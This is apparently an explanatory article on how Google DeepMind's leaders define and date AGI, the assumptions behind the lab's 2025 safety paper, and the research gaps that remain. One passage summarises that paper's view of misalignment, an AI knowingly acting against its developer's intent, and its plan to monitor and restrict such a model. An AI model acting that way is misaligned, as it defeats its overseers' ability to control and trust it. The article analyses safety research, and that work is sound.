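# Google DeepMind's leaders on AGI: missing breakthroughs, continuity and accelerating improvement

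## The people, the paper and the terms

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and makes the Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 as DeepMind. According to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026), their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Google bought the company in 2014 for £400 million, about $650 million at the time. In 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had surprised Google, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's other AI research unit, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab.

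Hassabis has said for years that AGI is near and that one or two breakthroughs are probably still missing. In April 2025, thirty researchers, including Legg, published the laboratory's plan for making AGI safe. Two of the plan's assumptions are that general capabilities will grow without large jumps relative to the resources put into them, and that progress may still accelerate sharply in calendar time once AI systems do AI research. It is not obvious that these claims are all consistent. Judging that requires knowing who made each claim and what they measure progress against.

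### Four leaders

Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for a system that predicts the structure of proteins, was chief executive of Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026, when he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He still heads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Google published the memos in which Pichai and Hassabis announced the change to staff as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis gave AGI as the reason, writing that he had worked towards it all his life and now felt that it was "close at hand". He wanted to hand over daily operations to have time for the big picture and for influencing what comes next. Pichai wrote that the two of them had long discussed such a role.

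The memo is good evidence of what Hassabis believes, or at least of what he wants his staff to think he believes. It is weaker evidence of why the change came when it did. Alphabet did not explain the timing, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*, but the change followed a bad summer. The flagship Gemini model had missed its planned June launch. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini's development, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the day of the announcement to start a company with several senior colleagues. Alphabet's shares fell by around 5% on the news, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). None of this contradicts the memo, since Hassabis had called AGI near long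 before that summer. But a company in this position has its own reasons to present a leadership change as a personal calling, and the memo adds no technical argument that AGI is near.

Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory day to day. He was previously its chief technology officer, and in his thirteen years there he started its deep learning team and led the work on DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games. Alphabet abolished the separate post of chief executive, and Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president who reports to Pichai. He oversees the development of the Gemini models, frontier research (work on the most capable systems), and the teams for the Gemini app and for outside developers. Hassabis, the laboratory's best-known forecaster of AGI, no longer directs the research meant to produce it. He advises Kavukcuoglu and will have few direct reports, a Google spokesperson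 told Reuters.

Legg has stayed throughout. He is Chief AGI Scientist and, according to Observer, leads the laboratory's technical AGI safety teams. On 16 September 2026 he launched the DeepMind Institute. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum for researchers from inside and outside the company. Its first three essays deal with AI safety, economic policy and principles for a "new utopianism", according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

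Suleyman was the laboratory's head of applied AI. He left Google in 2022 to found Inflection AI, a maker of personal AI assistants, with Reid Hoffman, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired him to lead Microsoft AI. He still held that post in November 2026, when Landymore wrote *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (2026). He now speaks about AGI as a DeepMind cofounder who works for a competitor. His statements help show how people with his background see AGI, but they reveal very little about what Google DeepMind currently thinks or plans.

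### The 2025 paper

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind intends to avoid severe harm from AGI, meaning incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. Rohin Shah is listed first, followed by 23 core contributors in alphabetical order and then six other people, including Legg. Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Suleyman are not authors.

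Shah and colleagues present the plan as Google DeepMind's approach, so readers can fairly take it as the laboratory's position on safety planning, but not as a statement of Hassabis's personal views. If something he said in an interview conflicts with the 2025 paper, he has disagreed with colleagues, which is much less damning than contradicting himself. Of the four leaders, only Legg has both made public forecasts and co-authored the paper, and he was not one of its core contributors.

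The paper is mostly about remedies. Shah and colleagues distinguish four sources of harm: misuse by people, misalignment (the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), honest mistakes by the system, and structural risks that arise from the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems. They address only misuse and misalignment, because they expect ordinary safety engineering to catch most mistakes and think structural risks call for new norms and institutions. To counter misuse, they would test models for dangerous capabilities, restrict access to models that have them, and guard those models against theft. To counter misalignment, the developer would first try to train a model that pursues the intended goals, with AI systems helping people judge its work. In case that fails, the developer would also monitor the model and limit what it can access, as a company would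 with an employee it did not trust.

As an illustration, they use a level of ability they call Exceptional AGI, meaning a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave the new risks of superintelligence, AI far beyond any human, to later work.

Shah and colleagues' safety plan depends on assumptions about how AI will develop. With most technologies, a developer can release a product in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. Shah and colleagues reject that method for severe harms, because the first failure may already do too much harm. But precautions taken years ahead, on thin evidence, may address the wrong problem. They therefore propose to work now on the risks whose underlying capabilities they can already foresee, and to put off the others until they have more evidence. Putting off a risk is safe only if developers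 can see the capability behind it coming, so the plan needs an assumption about whether AI advances in foreseeable steps. It also needs one about timing, because methods with strong theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time, while rougher ones are available sooner.

Shah and colleagues make five such assumptions:

1. **Current paradigm continuation:** for the foreseeable future, developers will go on building the most capable AI by learning and search, with growing compute and data and better algorithms.
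2. **No human ceiling:** AI capabilities will not stop advancing once they equal those of the most capable humans.
3. **Uncertain timelines:** nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, though it could plausibly be by 2030.
4. **Potential for accelerating improvement:** AI that automates research and development could set off a feedback loop in which progress speeds up further progress.
5. **Approximate continuity:** general AI capabilities will make no large jumps so long as the resources behind them grow gradually.

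The five predictions on the list do not carry equal weight. On timelines and acceleration, Shah and colleagues claim only that something is plausible and that a careful developer should be ready for it. If AI research never speeds itself up, they will have prepared for a danger that did not come. But they rely on continuity, and if it is false, the risks they have put off may arrive before anybody has worked on them. They also rely on the current paradigm. If a different way of building AI replaces it, they write, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to reconsider the approach from the ground up. This is relevant because the most prominent person in the laboratory thinks AGI may need new breakthroughs.

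They also ask readers to treat the approach as exploratory. They call it a research agenda with many open problems, and they expect to revise it as evidence comes in. Their evidence for the current paradigm extends about five years ahead, to 2030, because they think they can make informed estimates that far but not much further. The paper also predates Hassabis's memo by sixteen months, so a difference between the 2025 paper and a statement from late 2026 may simply reflect something learned in between.

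### Takeoff, inputs and calendar time

People who write about the future of AI use "takeoff" to mean the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. They draw the line between fast and slow takeoffs in different places, but one that took months would usually count as fast and one that took decades as slow. The usual argument for a fast takeoff is the feedback loop in the fourth assumption. AI systems do AI research, the research yields better AI systems, and these do the next round of research better or sooner. Shah and colleagues also use an older name for the result, an intelligence explosion.

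"Fast" here means fast in calendar time. One can also measure progress against its inputs: compute (the amount of calculation developers can afford), data, and research and development effort, whether from people or AI systems. The same events can look very different under the two measures.

Suppose, for example, that a score for general capability rises by 10 points every time the inputs double. In the steady case, the inputs double once a year. In the accelerating case, AI systems take over more and more of the research, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

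| Doubling of inputs | Points gained | Steady case | Accelerating case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10 | 12 months | 6 months |
| Third | 10 | 12 months | 3 months |
| Fourth | 10 | 12 months | 1.5 months |
| Total | 40 | 48 months | 22.5 months |

Progress that is perfectly smooth relative to inputs can still be explosive over time. The score rises 10 points per doubling in both cases, so a graph of score against doublings shows the same straight line. On a graph against time, the accelerating case bends sharply upwards, with the last 10 points arriving in about six weeks. If the waiting times kept halving forever, they would add up to 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 24 months, so every doubling would happen before the end of the second year. In reality, something such as the supply of chips or electricity would run out first.

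Suppose the first two doublings bring 10 points each and the third brings 60. The third is a jump, or discontinuity, in the sense that concerns Shah and colleagues, even if it takes a whole year. Because a jump depends on the gain per doubling and not on how long the doubling takes, someone can expect a fast takeoff without expecting jumps.

Both measures matter to a safety team. If the team tests its models after every doubling, it sees the same 10-point step between tests in both cases in the table. In the accelerating case, however, the time it has to understand the results and act on them shrinks from a year to six weeks. Shah and colleagues write that acceleration would leave very little calendar time to notice problems and respond, and they suggest that AI systems may have to take on more of the safety work as well.

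The example treats inputs as a quantity that one can count and double, which is roughly true of compute but not of ideas. The breakthroughs Hassabis has in mind are ideas. They are research advances on the scale of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, or AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. A single good idea may need little extra compute and still improve a system a great deal. The line stays fairly smooth if the inputs include the years of research behind the idea, but it jumps if they include only compute.

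The question is whether AGI can be near, need new ideas, arrive without a jump and still speed up sharply. The last two are compatible, as the table shows, but the need for new ideas is harder to reconcile with the rest. Nobody can schedule a discovery, so anyone who says that AGI is a few years off and that it depends on an unmade discovery needs a reason to expect that discovery in time. The discovery might also raise capabilities all at once, which Shah and colleagues assume will not happen. And AI may need the missing ability to work as a researcher, in which case the feedback loop could not fully close until people had found the idea.

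## What the leaders mean by AGI and when they expect it

For years, Hassabis and Legg have both given dates for AGI, but they define it differently, and neither definition quite matches what Shah and colleagues call Exceptional AGI. Some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive therefore comes from these different definitions.

### The bar each of them sets

Hassabis has the most demanding definition of AGI. In April 2025 he told TIME that AGI means a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and he complained that other people had watered the definition down, in some cases to raise money. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) also reports a test he proposed, which is whether the system could have come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, from the information Einstein had in the 1900s. Proving a conjecture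 (a mathematical statement that experts suspect is true but haven't proved) would not be enough. The system would have to think of conjectures as interesting as the famous ones, and Hassabis thought existing AI could not yet generate hypotheses like that.

Perrigo had just reminded Hassabis that two rivals expected AGI much sooner than he did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected it during Donald Trump's presidency, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it could come as early as 2026. Hassabis called such forecasts "ultra-short" and attributed part of the difference to definitions. He agreed when Perrigo suggested that the rivals had an economic definition in mind, a system that does valuable work better or more cheaply than a person.

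In a January 2026 interview at Davos, Hassabis set an even higher standard for AGI. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that it had to show all human cognitive capabilities, adding "And I mean all", as heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him. That included founding a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart might, and not just imitating what exists. In the transcript printed in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), Hassabis also required physical intelligence, the control over a body that elite athletes have, which he had not mentioned to TIME. He said robotics was still far from it.

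By October 2026, Hassabis's thought experiment was called the Einstein test, and a profile of him in WSJ Magazine described it. Reports of the profile disagree about the dates used in the test. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, a system is trained on what people knew up to 1911 and must then derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026), the system is trained on knowledge up to 1901 and must then make Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

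These would be quite different tests. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, from which he later developed general relativity. A system with the later cutoff would start with his best clues and have one theory to finish, while a system with the earlier cutoff would need to make several discoveries in separate parts of physics without those clues. The TIME interview supports general relativity as the target, but not the 1911 cutoff.

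Either version would be hard to run. The developers would have to keep every trace of later physics out of the training data, and the writing that survives from before 1911 is a small fraction of the data current models are trained on. If the system failed, the cause might just be too little training data.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had prepared with the company's model Claude, according to Inc. Russia. The proof is a concrete example of solving a problem as opposed to posing one, since Bernhard Riemann had stated the conjecture, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. The original proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finished independent technical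 checks within a week, and the proof passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for a solution, had not yet accepted it.

Hassabis had told TIME that he was "pretty sure" AI systems would soon solve one of the Millennium problems. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis stands, he was right, but it does not meet his own standard for AGI, because Riemann supplied the conjecture. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), people also still set the research agenda and supplied the initial strategies for that month's results. A mathematical approach to quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran developed with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes closer to Hassabis's standard, because it at least proposes new physics. But physicists are still debating it, and the test Hassabis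 described does not involve a physicist working with the model.

In 2023 Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that by AGI he meant a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, possibly more (transcript in Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*). He has since called this level "minimal AGI". His "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence lies beyond it. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarises these levels from a December 2025 interview. Hassabis's definition of AGI roughly matches Legg's full AGI, except that Hassabis also includes athletics.

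Legg does not believe a single test could settle whether a system is AGI, because general intelligence means having no gaps. He would give the system a very broad set of tasks that people can typically do. If it passed them all, a team with access to every detail of the system would spend months looking for an ordinary cognitive task at which it fell short. If they found none, he would call it minimal AGI. The result would depend on how hard and how cleverly the team looked. Unlike the Einstein test, though, this procedure could be carried out on a model trained in the usual way.

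Shah and colleagues use Exceptional AGI, which is level 4 on a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. The 99th-percentile standard covers "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning new skills, as well as ordinary professional ones. Level 3 requires only the 90th percentile, and a level 5 system outperforms all humans, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). Morris and colleagues chose level 4 as the point at which many of the most severe risks are likely to emerge. Level 4 requires very high skill across a "wide range" of tasks, which can leave some out. The system doesn't need a body or Einstein's level of genius.

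A hypothetical system writes software, drafts contracts, proves theorems and reads medical records better than 99 of 100 skilled adults, and learns new professional skills as well as they do. But it cannot follow a two-hour film well enough to say why the heroine left her husband. This system is an Exceptional AGI because it performs at that level across a wide range of tasks. It is not even a minimal AGI in Legg's sense, because most people can follow a film.

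| What the system can do | Exceptional AGI | Legg's minimal AGI | Legg's full AGI | Hassabis, April 2025 | Hassabis, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert office work, but not films | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Also films and every other typical cognitive task | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Also new theories and new genres of art | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Also the bodily control of an elite athlete | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

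Years might pass between the first row and the last. The system in the first row could already do a great deal of harm, and Shah and colleagues would want their precautions in place by then. Hassabis could still truthfully say at that point that AGI had not arrived.

### The forecasts in calendar years

Legg's forecast has hardly changed in fifteen years. In 2010 he predicted that AGI would take twenty years, as Hassabis recalled on the 20VC podcast (reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*). In 2011 he wrote on his blog that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023) traces the idea to Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which Legg read in 2001. Kurzweil convinced him that computing power and data would grow exponentially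 for at least a few decades. Legg reasoned that this would give researchers a strong incentive to find algorithms that could use such large amounts of both, and that they would probably succeed.

He repeated the forecast in 2023 and again in March 2024, when he added that practical deployment was decades away because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature. According to CNA, he was still "comfortable" with the forecast in September 2026 and thought it premature to say that anyone had achieved AGI. Inc. Russia reports that he raised the probability from 50% to 65% at the end of November, after that month's run of scientific results. The forecast is for minimal AGI. That label is newer than the forecast, but the definition he gave Patel in 2023 described the same level, so he has not lowered the standard since then.

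Legg has kept his probability of AGI by the end of 2028 at 50% since 2011, although the years without AGI would normally lower it. Suppose that in 2011 he gave AGI a chance *q* of arriving before September 2026, as part of that 50%. If he had since learned only that it did not arrive, his chance for the remaining two years or so should have fallen to (0.5 − *q*) / (1 − *q*). That is 44% for *q* = 10% and 29% for *q* = 30%. It stays at 50% only if *q* was zero, meaning he gave AGI no chance of arriving before then. More likely he has seen progress that offset the years without AGI.

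Hassabis has made more forecasts, and they have varied more. In May 2023 he thought human-level AI could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). By December 2025 he was telling Axios it was five to ten years away (Tom's Guide, 2026, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*). At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 he said AGI might arrive within five years, according to *World approaching a 'Threshold Moment' in AI with Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (The New Indian Express, 2026), though Kanchwala mentions other outlets that reported a longer window from the same summit. In May 2026 he told a Stanford audience it would arrive in 2030, plus or minus a year. The automatic transcript published by McDowell (2026) has "20, 30", but 2030 fits his remark just before that AGI was only a few years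 away, and Marcus also heard 2030.

The table adds each number of years to the date on which he or Legg said it.

| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Calendar years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Legg | Twenty years | About 2030 | The Decoder |
| 2011 | Legg | 50% by 2028 | By 2028 | IBTimes UK |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | Could be "just a few years" | From about 2026 | Bove |
| March 2024 | Legg | 50% by 2028 | By 2028 | ITPro Today |
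| April 2025 | Hassabis | Maybe five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Perrigo |
| December 2025 | Hassabis | Five to ten years | End of 2030 to end of 2035 | Tom's Guide |
| December 2025 | Legg | 50% for minimal AGI by 2028, full AGI three to six years later | Full AGI 2031 to 2034 | The Decoder |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 | heise online |
| February 2026 | Hassabis | Potentially within five years | By early 2031 | The New Indian Express |
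| April 2026 | Hassabis | "Very good chance" within five years | By spring 2031 | The Decoder |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
| September 2026 | Legg | Still 50% for minimal AGI by 2028 | By 2028 | CNA |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala |
| November 2026 | Legg | 65% by 2028 | By 2028 | Inc. Russia |

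Hassabis's dates for AGI moved later at first, and moved earlier only in 2026. His May 2023 estimate of a few years would have meant the second half of the 2020s, but two years later he was talking about 2030 to 2035. From April 2025 to January 2026 he kept using the same phrase for how far away AGI was, so his window moved nine months later.

The WSJ profile gives his previous estimate as three to five years, which probably refers to what he thought in the spring, not to the five to ten years he gave at Davos. Counted from May 2026, three to five years is 2029 to 2031, the range he gave at Stanford. If so, the October change, which got the headlines, was smaller than the one before it. The midpoint of his range moved three years between January and May, from about the middle of 2033 to the middle of 2030, and a little over one year between May and October, to the spring of 2029.

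### Marcus's two Hassabises

Marcus noticed the larger change just after the Stanford talk, when he contrasted two statements by Demis Hassabis. In one, Hassabis expected AGI in 2030, give or take a year, and in the other he expected it between 2031 and 2036. Marcus prefers the 2031 to 2036 forecast. He shares the definition of AGI that Hassabis gave at Davos and, for the reasons Hassabis gave there, concludes that AGI will not come this decade.

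The two ranges share only the year 2031, so Marcus is right that they do not fit together well. It is less clear that Hassabis contradicted himself, because he might have talked about different things on the two occasions, described one opinion loosely, or changed his mind.

Hassabis's earlier forecasts suggest that a change of definition does not explain why he shortened his forecast by three years. He may have dropped physical intelligence from his definition of AGI, which could bring the date forward without any change in his view of the technology. He required it at Davos, but at Stanford he spoke only of "really general artificial intelligence" and then of agents and tool use, which don't involve physical skill. However, he forecast five to ten years in April 2025, when his definition was purely cognitive, and again in January 2026, after he had added physical intelligence. If adding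 the requirement did not lengthen the forecast, dropping it should not have shortened it by three years.

Loose wording explains more of the variation in Hassabis's forecasts. He told TIME that his forecast was "like a probability distribution", meaning that he spreads his expectations over many years. Suppose he believed throughout the first half of 2026 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by early 2031. He could then fairly speak of a very good chance within five years, and "2030, plus or minus a year" would roughly describe the middle of his distribution. He claimed this kind of consistency on 20VC in April, when he said that the lab was "pretty much on track" with the twenty years Legg had predicted in 2010. His Davos answer of "five to ten years" is harder to reconcile with even odds on the next five years, because it leaves out the half of the probability that falls within them.

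Hassabis also said at Stanford that agents and tool use had become useful that year, and that several things he had expected a bit later were already happening. It was reasonable for him to revise his forecast in response. Loose wording therefore probably explains part of the gap, and a real change of mind explains much of the rest, with the definition contributing little.

But part of Marcus's complaint still holds. In January, Hassabis said current systems were nowhere near as inventive as an Einstein or a Picasso, and he treated that inventiveness as part of AGI. In May, he moved his forecast earlier because of agents. An agent that can book travel or work through a long programming task is more useful, but that does not bring it closer to inventing general relativity. Hassabis gave a reason for optimism about one part of his definition but shortened the forecast for all of it. Marcus,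 however, infers too much from the January answer. How far current systems are from such invention is weak evidence of how fast they are approaching it, and by Marcus's own account, Hassabis thought ten years might be enough.

### October, and the wish to be heard

Hassabis explained the October forecast in much the same way, telling WSJ Magazine, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to agents, which can carry out tasks with many steps, use tools and make decisions, and recalls that in May he described them to Axios as a kind of practice run for AGI. He has not openly lowered his bar. In Kanchwala's account, he still means the full range of human cognitive abilities and still offers the Einstein test. In December 2025 his range for AGI, roughly 2030 to 2035, closely matched Legg's range of 2031 to 2034 for full AGI, the comparable milestone.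 In October Hassabis expected AGI no later than late 2029, so unless Legg has also brought his forecast for full AGI forward, the two founders now differ by more than a year. Hassabis is also now close to the date he called ultra-short when Altman gave it, the end of Trump's term in January 2029.

According to Tom's Guide, he acknowledged in the same Axios interview in May that he also meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. At Stanford, he gave a similar reason for telling Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He said that "society needs to hear that", because there was not long to prepare.

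Hassabis's wish to be heard gives him a reason to favor the early end of his range in public, and listeners cannot tell how much this affects the number he gives. His forecast may still be sincere, since a person who truly expected AGI in three years would also want governments to act. At Stanford he said that some of his peers were much too certain, and suggested that the public might detect ulterior motives, such as raising money, behind their messages. His own motive is more respectable, but his forecasts need a similar adjustment. The trend in his statements is better evidence than any single figure, because he presumably had the same motive in January.

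### "Plausible by 2030"

Shah and colleagues needed to show only that AGI could plausibly arrive before the end of the decade, not to forecast when it will. They support this with earlier forecasts, which vary widely and are rarely about the same thing.

The oldest forecast dates from 1970, when I. J. Good expected a machine of human ability in 1993, give or take ten years. In 2020, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to match the human brain and when somebody would pay for it. Her median for AI with an impact like the industrial revolution's was 2052, and two years later she moved it to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. Davidson used a growth model that accounts for rising research spending and got a median of 2043. In an earlier study, he had estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 by reasoning only from comparable cases, without considering how AI works. Surveys of AI researchers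 asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave an even chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022, and by 2047 in 2023.

Shah and colleagues rely most on Metaculus, a website where people make and score predictions, for the early end of the range. In May 2020 its users gave an AI system a 26% chance of passing a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, and in October 2024 they gave it an 80% chance. In this version, three judges each interview the AI system and three people for two hours apiece, and the system passes if at least two judges take it for a human. But a system could pass for human in conversation without reaching the 99th percentile of skilled adults at law or engineering, so this is weak support for Exceptional AGI by 2030. Cotra's 15% is more relevant, although her target also differs from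 Exceptional AGI. Together these forecasts show only that nobody can rule out AGI by 2030, and Shah and colleagues claim no more than that.

They also openly acknowledge how poor such predictions have been. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions about AI and found that experts contradicted one another, that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of laypeople, and that forecasters often chose dates 15 to 25 years ahead. Legg's predictions in 2010 and 2011 were for twenty and seventeen years ahead, within that suspicious range. Unlike most of the other forecasters, he has kept the same date as it has approached.

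When the paper came out in April 2025, it was consistent with Hassabis's view. He told TIME that month that AGI was maybe five to ten years off, which put the early end of his range at 2030, a date Shah and colleagues considered plausible. By October 2026 his whole range fell before 2030. His standard for AGI is higher than theirs in almost every respect, so he presumably expects Exceptional AGI at least as soon. He now expects the early arrival that they had prepared for as one possibility among many.

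To prepare for the possibility that AGI comes early, they also left out foundational research that could take many years but might eventually make AI safer. That research would have come too late if AGI arrives in 2029, but there would have been time for it if AGI arrives in the 2040s, in line with Cotra's revised median, Davidson's median and the 2023 survey.

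## The breakthroughs that Hassabis says are missing

Hassabis expects today's large models to be part of the first AGI, but he thinks they may not be enough, and that AGI may still need one or two ideas as important as the transformer or AlphaGo. He expects scaling (training larger models with more data and compute) to keep improving models, though by less than it did at first. On Google DeepMind's podcast at the end of 2025 (transcribed by Versolexis), he said that new models no longer doubled the previous scores on every benchmark, as they might have three or four years earlier, but still improved enough to justify the investment. He added that the laboratory put about half its effort into scaling and half into innovation, and that he was betting AGI would need both.

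Hassabis takes a middle position. He told Kantrowitz that large general-purpose models would certainly be a key component of AGI, and that the open question was whether they would be the only one. According to Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of the Davos interview, he disagrees with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who considers large language models a dead end on the way to AGI.

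### How firmly he says "needed"

Hassabis has been firm that AGI needs certain abilities, but much less sure that building them requires new ideas. On the podcast, he called continual learning (gaining lasting knowledge and skills after training has ended) a critical missing piece that AGI will need.

Hassabis made his firmest statement that breakthroughs are missing in an interview with Axios in December 2025. TeamDay's *How Demis Hassabis Sees the Path to AGI* reports that he thought "one or two more transformer-level breakthroughs" were still required. It also gives a milder version, that scaling alone probably won't lead to AGI. At Davos in January, when asked whether scaling would be enough or new innovations were necessary, he answered, "If you were to push me, I would be in the latter camp."

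By April he was telling Y Combinator, a startup investor, that things "might" be missing. The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis named his AGI year* (2026) says he gives 50/50 odds that the remaining gaps need new ideas. At Stanford in May he did not say how many breakthroughs were missing, but he said that "we can see what extra things are needed to be done" and that all the leading labs were working on them, according to the transcript McDowell published. His words could describe research or engineering.

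So Hassabis seems to have moved from saying that breakthroughs are "probably" needed to giving even odds, in the same months that his AGI forecast shortened. This would help explain the shorter forecast. But the even odds are the newsletter's paraphrase, and on the podcast in December he had already called the need for innovation a bet, so the change may be small.

It is not clear that Hassabis still thought AGI needed a breakthrough in October 2026, when he forecast it in two to three years. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a reprint of the WSJ Magazine profile, gives the forecast after his definition of AGI, without making it conditional on breakthroughs. Tom's Guide discussed the forecast alongside a list of unsolved problems, but took the list from the April interview. Anyone who says that Hassabis expects AGI within three years and thinks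 it needs a breakthrough is combining statements he made six months apart.

His colleagues do not all put it his way. Legg told Patel in 2023 that he saw no big obstacles and expected further research to fix most of the shortcomings of existing models, including their memory. That sounds more like steady research than waiting for another breakthrough like the transformer. In *What comes after AGI?* (2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Tim Genewein, a research scientist at the laboratory, treats a change of technological paradigm as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. According to a Russian summary of the essay, *Что будет после AGI* (2026), he finds present models limited in continual learning, world models, decision-making and forming new concepts, and reports that researchers disagree about whether better versions of existing designs can remove these limits. Kavukcuoglu's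 view matters most in practice, because he can change how the laboratory divides its effort between scaling and new ideas.

### Learning and memory

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights, and after release they normally stay fixed. The model can still use new information in its context window, the material it can process at one time, but this does not change the weights, so the model does not retain the information after the session ends.

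Suppose an accountant tells an AI assistant on Monday that one client's invoices must be in euros. The assistant gets the rest of Monday's invoices right, but on Tuesday, in a new session, it writes them in pounds again. The accountant can keep a file of corrections and load it every morning, but this works less well for skills than for facts. An employee who has handled a thousand invoices gets better at noticing odd ones, and couldn't write down everything she has learned.

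Developers could keep training the model while people use it, but it may then get worse at things it could already do, because the numbers that change to store a new lesson also store old ones. The AI Corner lists this among the unsolved problems. Some of DeepMind's game-playing systems did learn from experience. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, improved by playing against itself, and the result of each game showed whether it had played well. An invoice assistant has no such measure of success, and a user's correction may be wrong.

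Google has started with features it calls personal intelligence, which adapt its assistant to the user. In January, Hassabis described them as "first baby steps" and said that getting the model itself to change through use "has not been cracked yet", according to Stellar Moments. In April he said that the lack of continual learning was one reason agents could not do whole tasks. He had seen people run dozens of agents for 40 hours, but not results that justified the effort. A month later at Stanford he called agents useful at work. The two remarks would be consistent if agents handle parts of a job and a person has to connect them.

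Memory is a closely related problem. Developers have mostly dealt with it by making the context window larger, which Hassabis called "duct tape". Context windows are measured in tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides text or images. Live video can fill a million-token window in 20 minutes, according to The AI Corner. Even if a window could hold a month of someone's life, the model would still have to find the one relevant moment in it. The brain instead keeps what matters and discards most of the rest.

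Hassabis studied the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, for his doctorate, and DeepMind borrowed an idea from it early on. Its Atari program stored moments from past games and trained on them again, much as the brain replays the day's events during sleep. This method, called experience replay, helped because the program's weights were still changing. A released model with fixed weights can look up a stored moment but cannot train on it. A method for selecting the important parts of each day's experience and safely adding them to the weights would therefore fill both gaps.

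### Planning and world models

People plan on several time scales at once, and Hassabis said at Davos that existing systems plan on only one. A student may spend four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years. Within that plan she chooses courses for the term, and within the term she decides what to read tonight. If she fails a course, she changes her plan for the term but keeps her plan for the degree. An agent without these levels may spend hours repairing a failed step that the overall goal no longer requires.

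AlphaGo could plan far ahead because the rules of Go determine exactly what the board looks like after each move. It used a neural network to pick out promising moves and then searched through what might follow. A robot picking up a cup has no such rules for predicting what will happen if it grips the cup too near the rim. To plan in the same way, the robot needs a world model, a system that predicts how things move and what causes what. Language models learn more of this from text than Hassabis expected. But text rarely describes the angle of a joint or the feel of a surface, because people learn such things by experience.

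Google DeepMind has worked on this with two systems. Genie 3 generates a virtual world that a user can move around in, and SIMA 2 is an agent, built on Gemini, that follows instructions in virtual worlds such as the space game *No Man's Sky*. The researchers then put a SIMA agent inside a world that Genie was generating. Hassabis hopes this could become a training loop in which the systems set and solve millions of increasingly difficult tasks without people designing each one.

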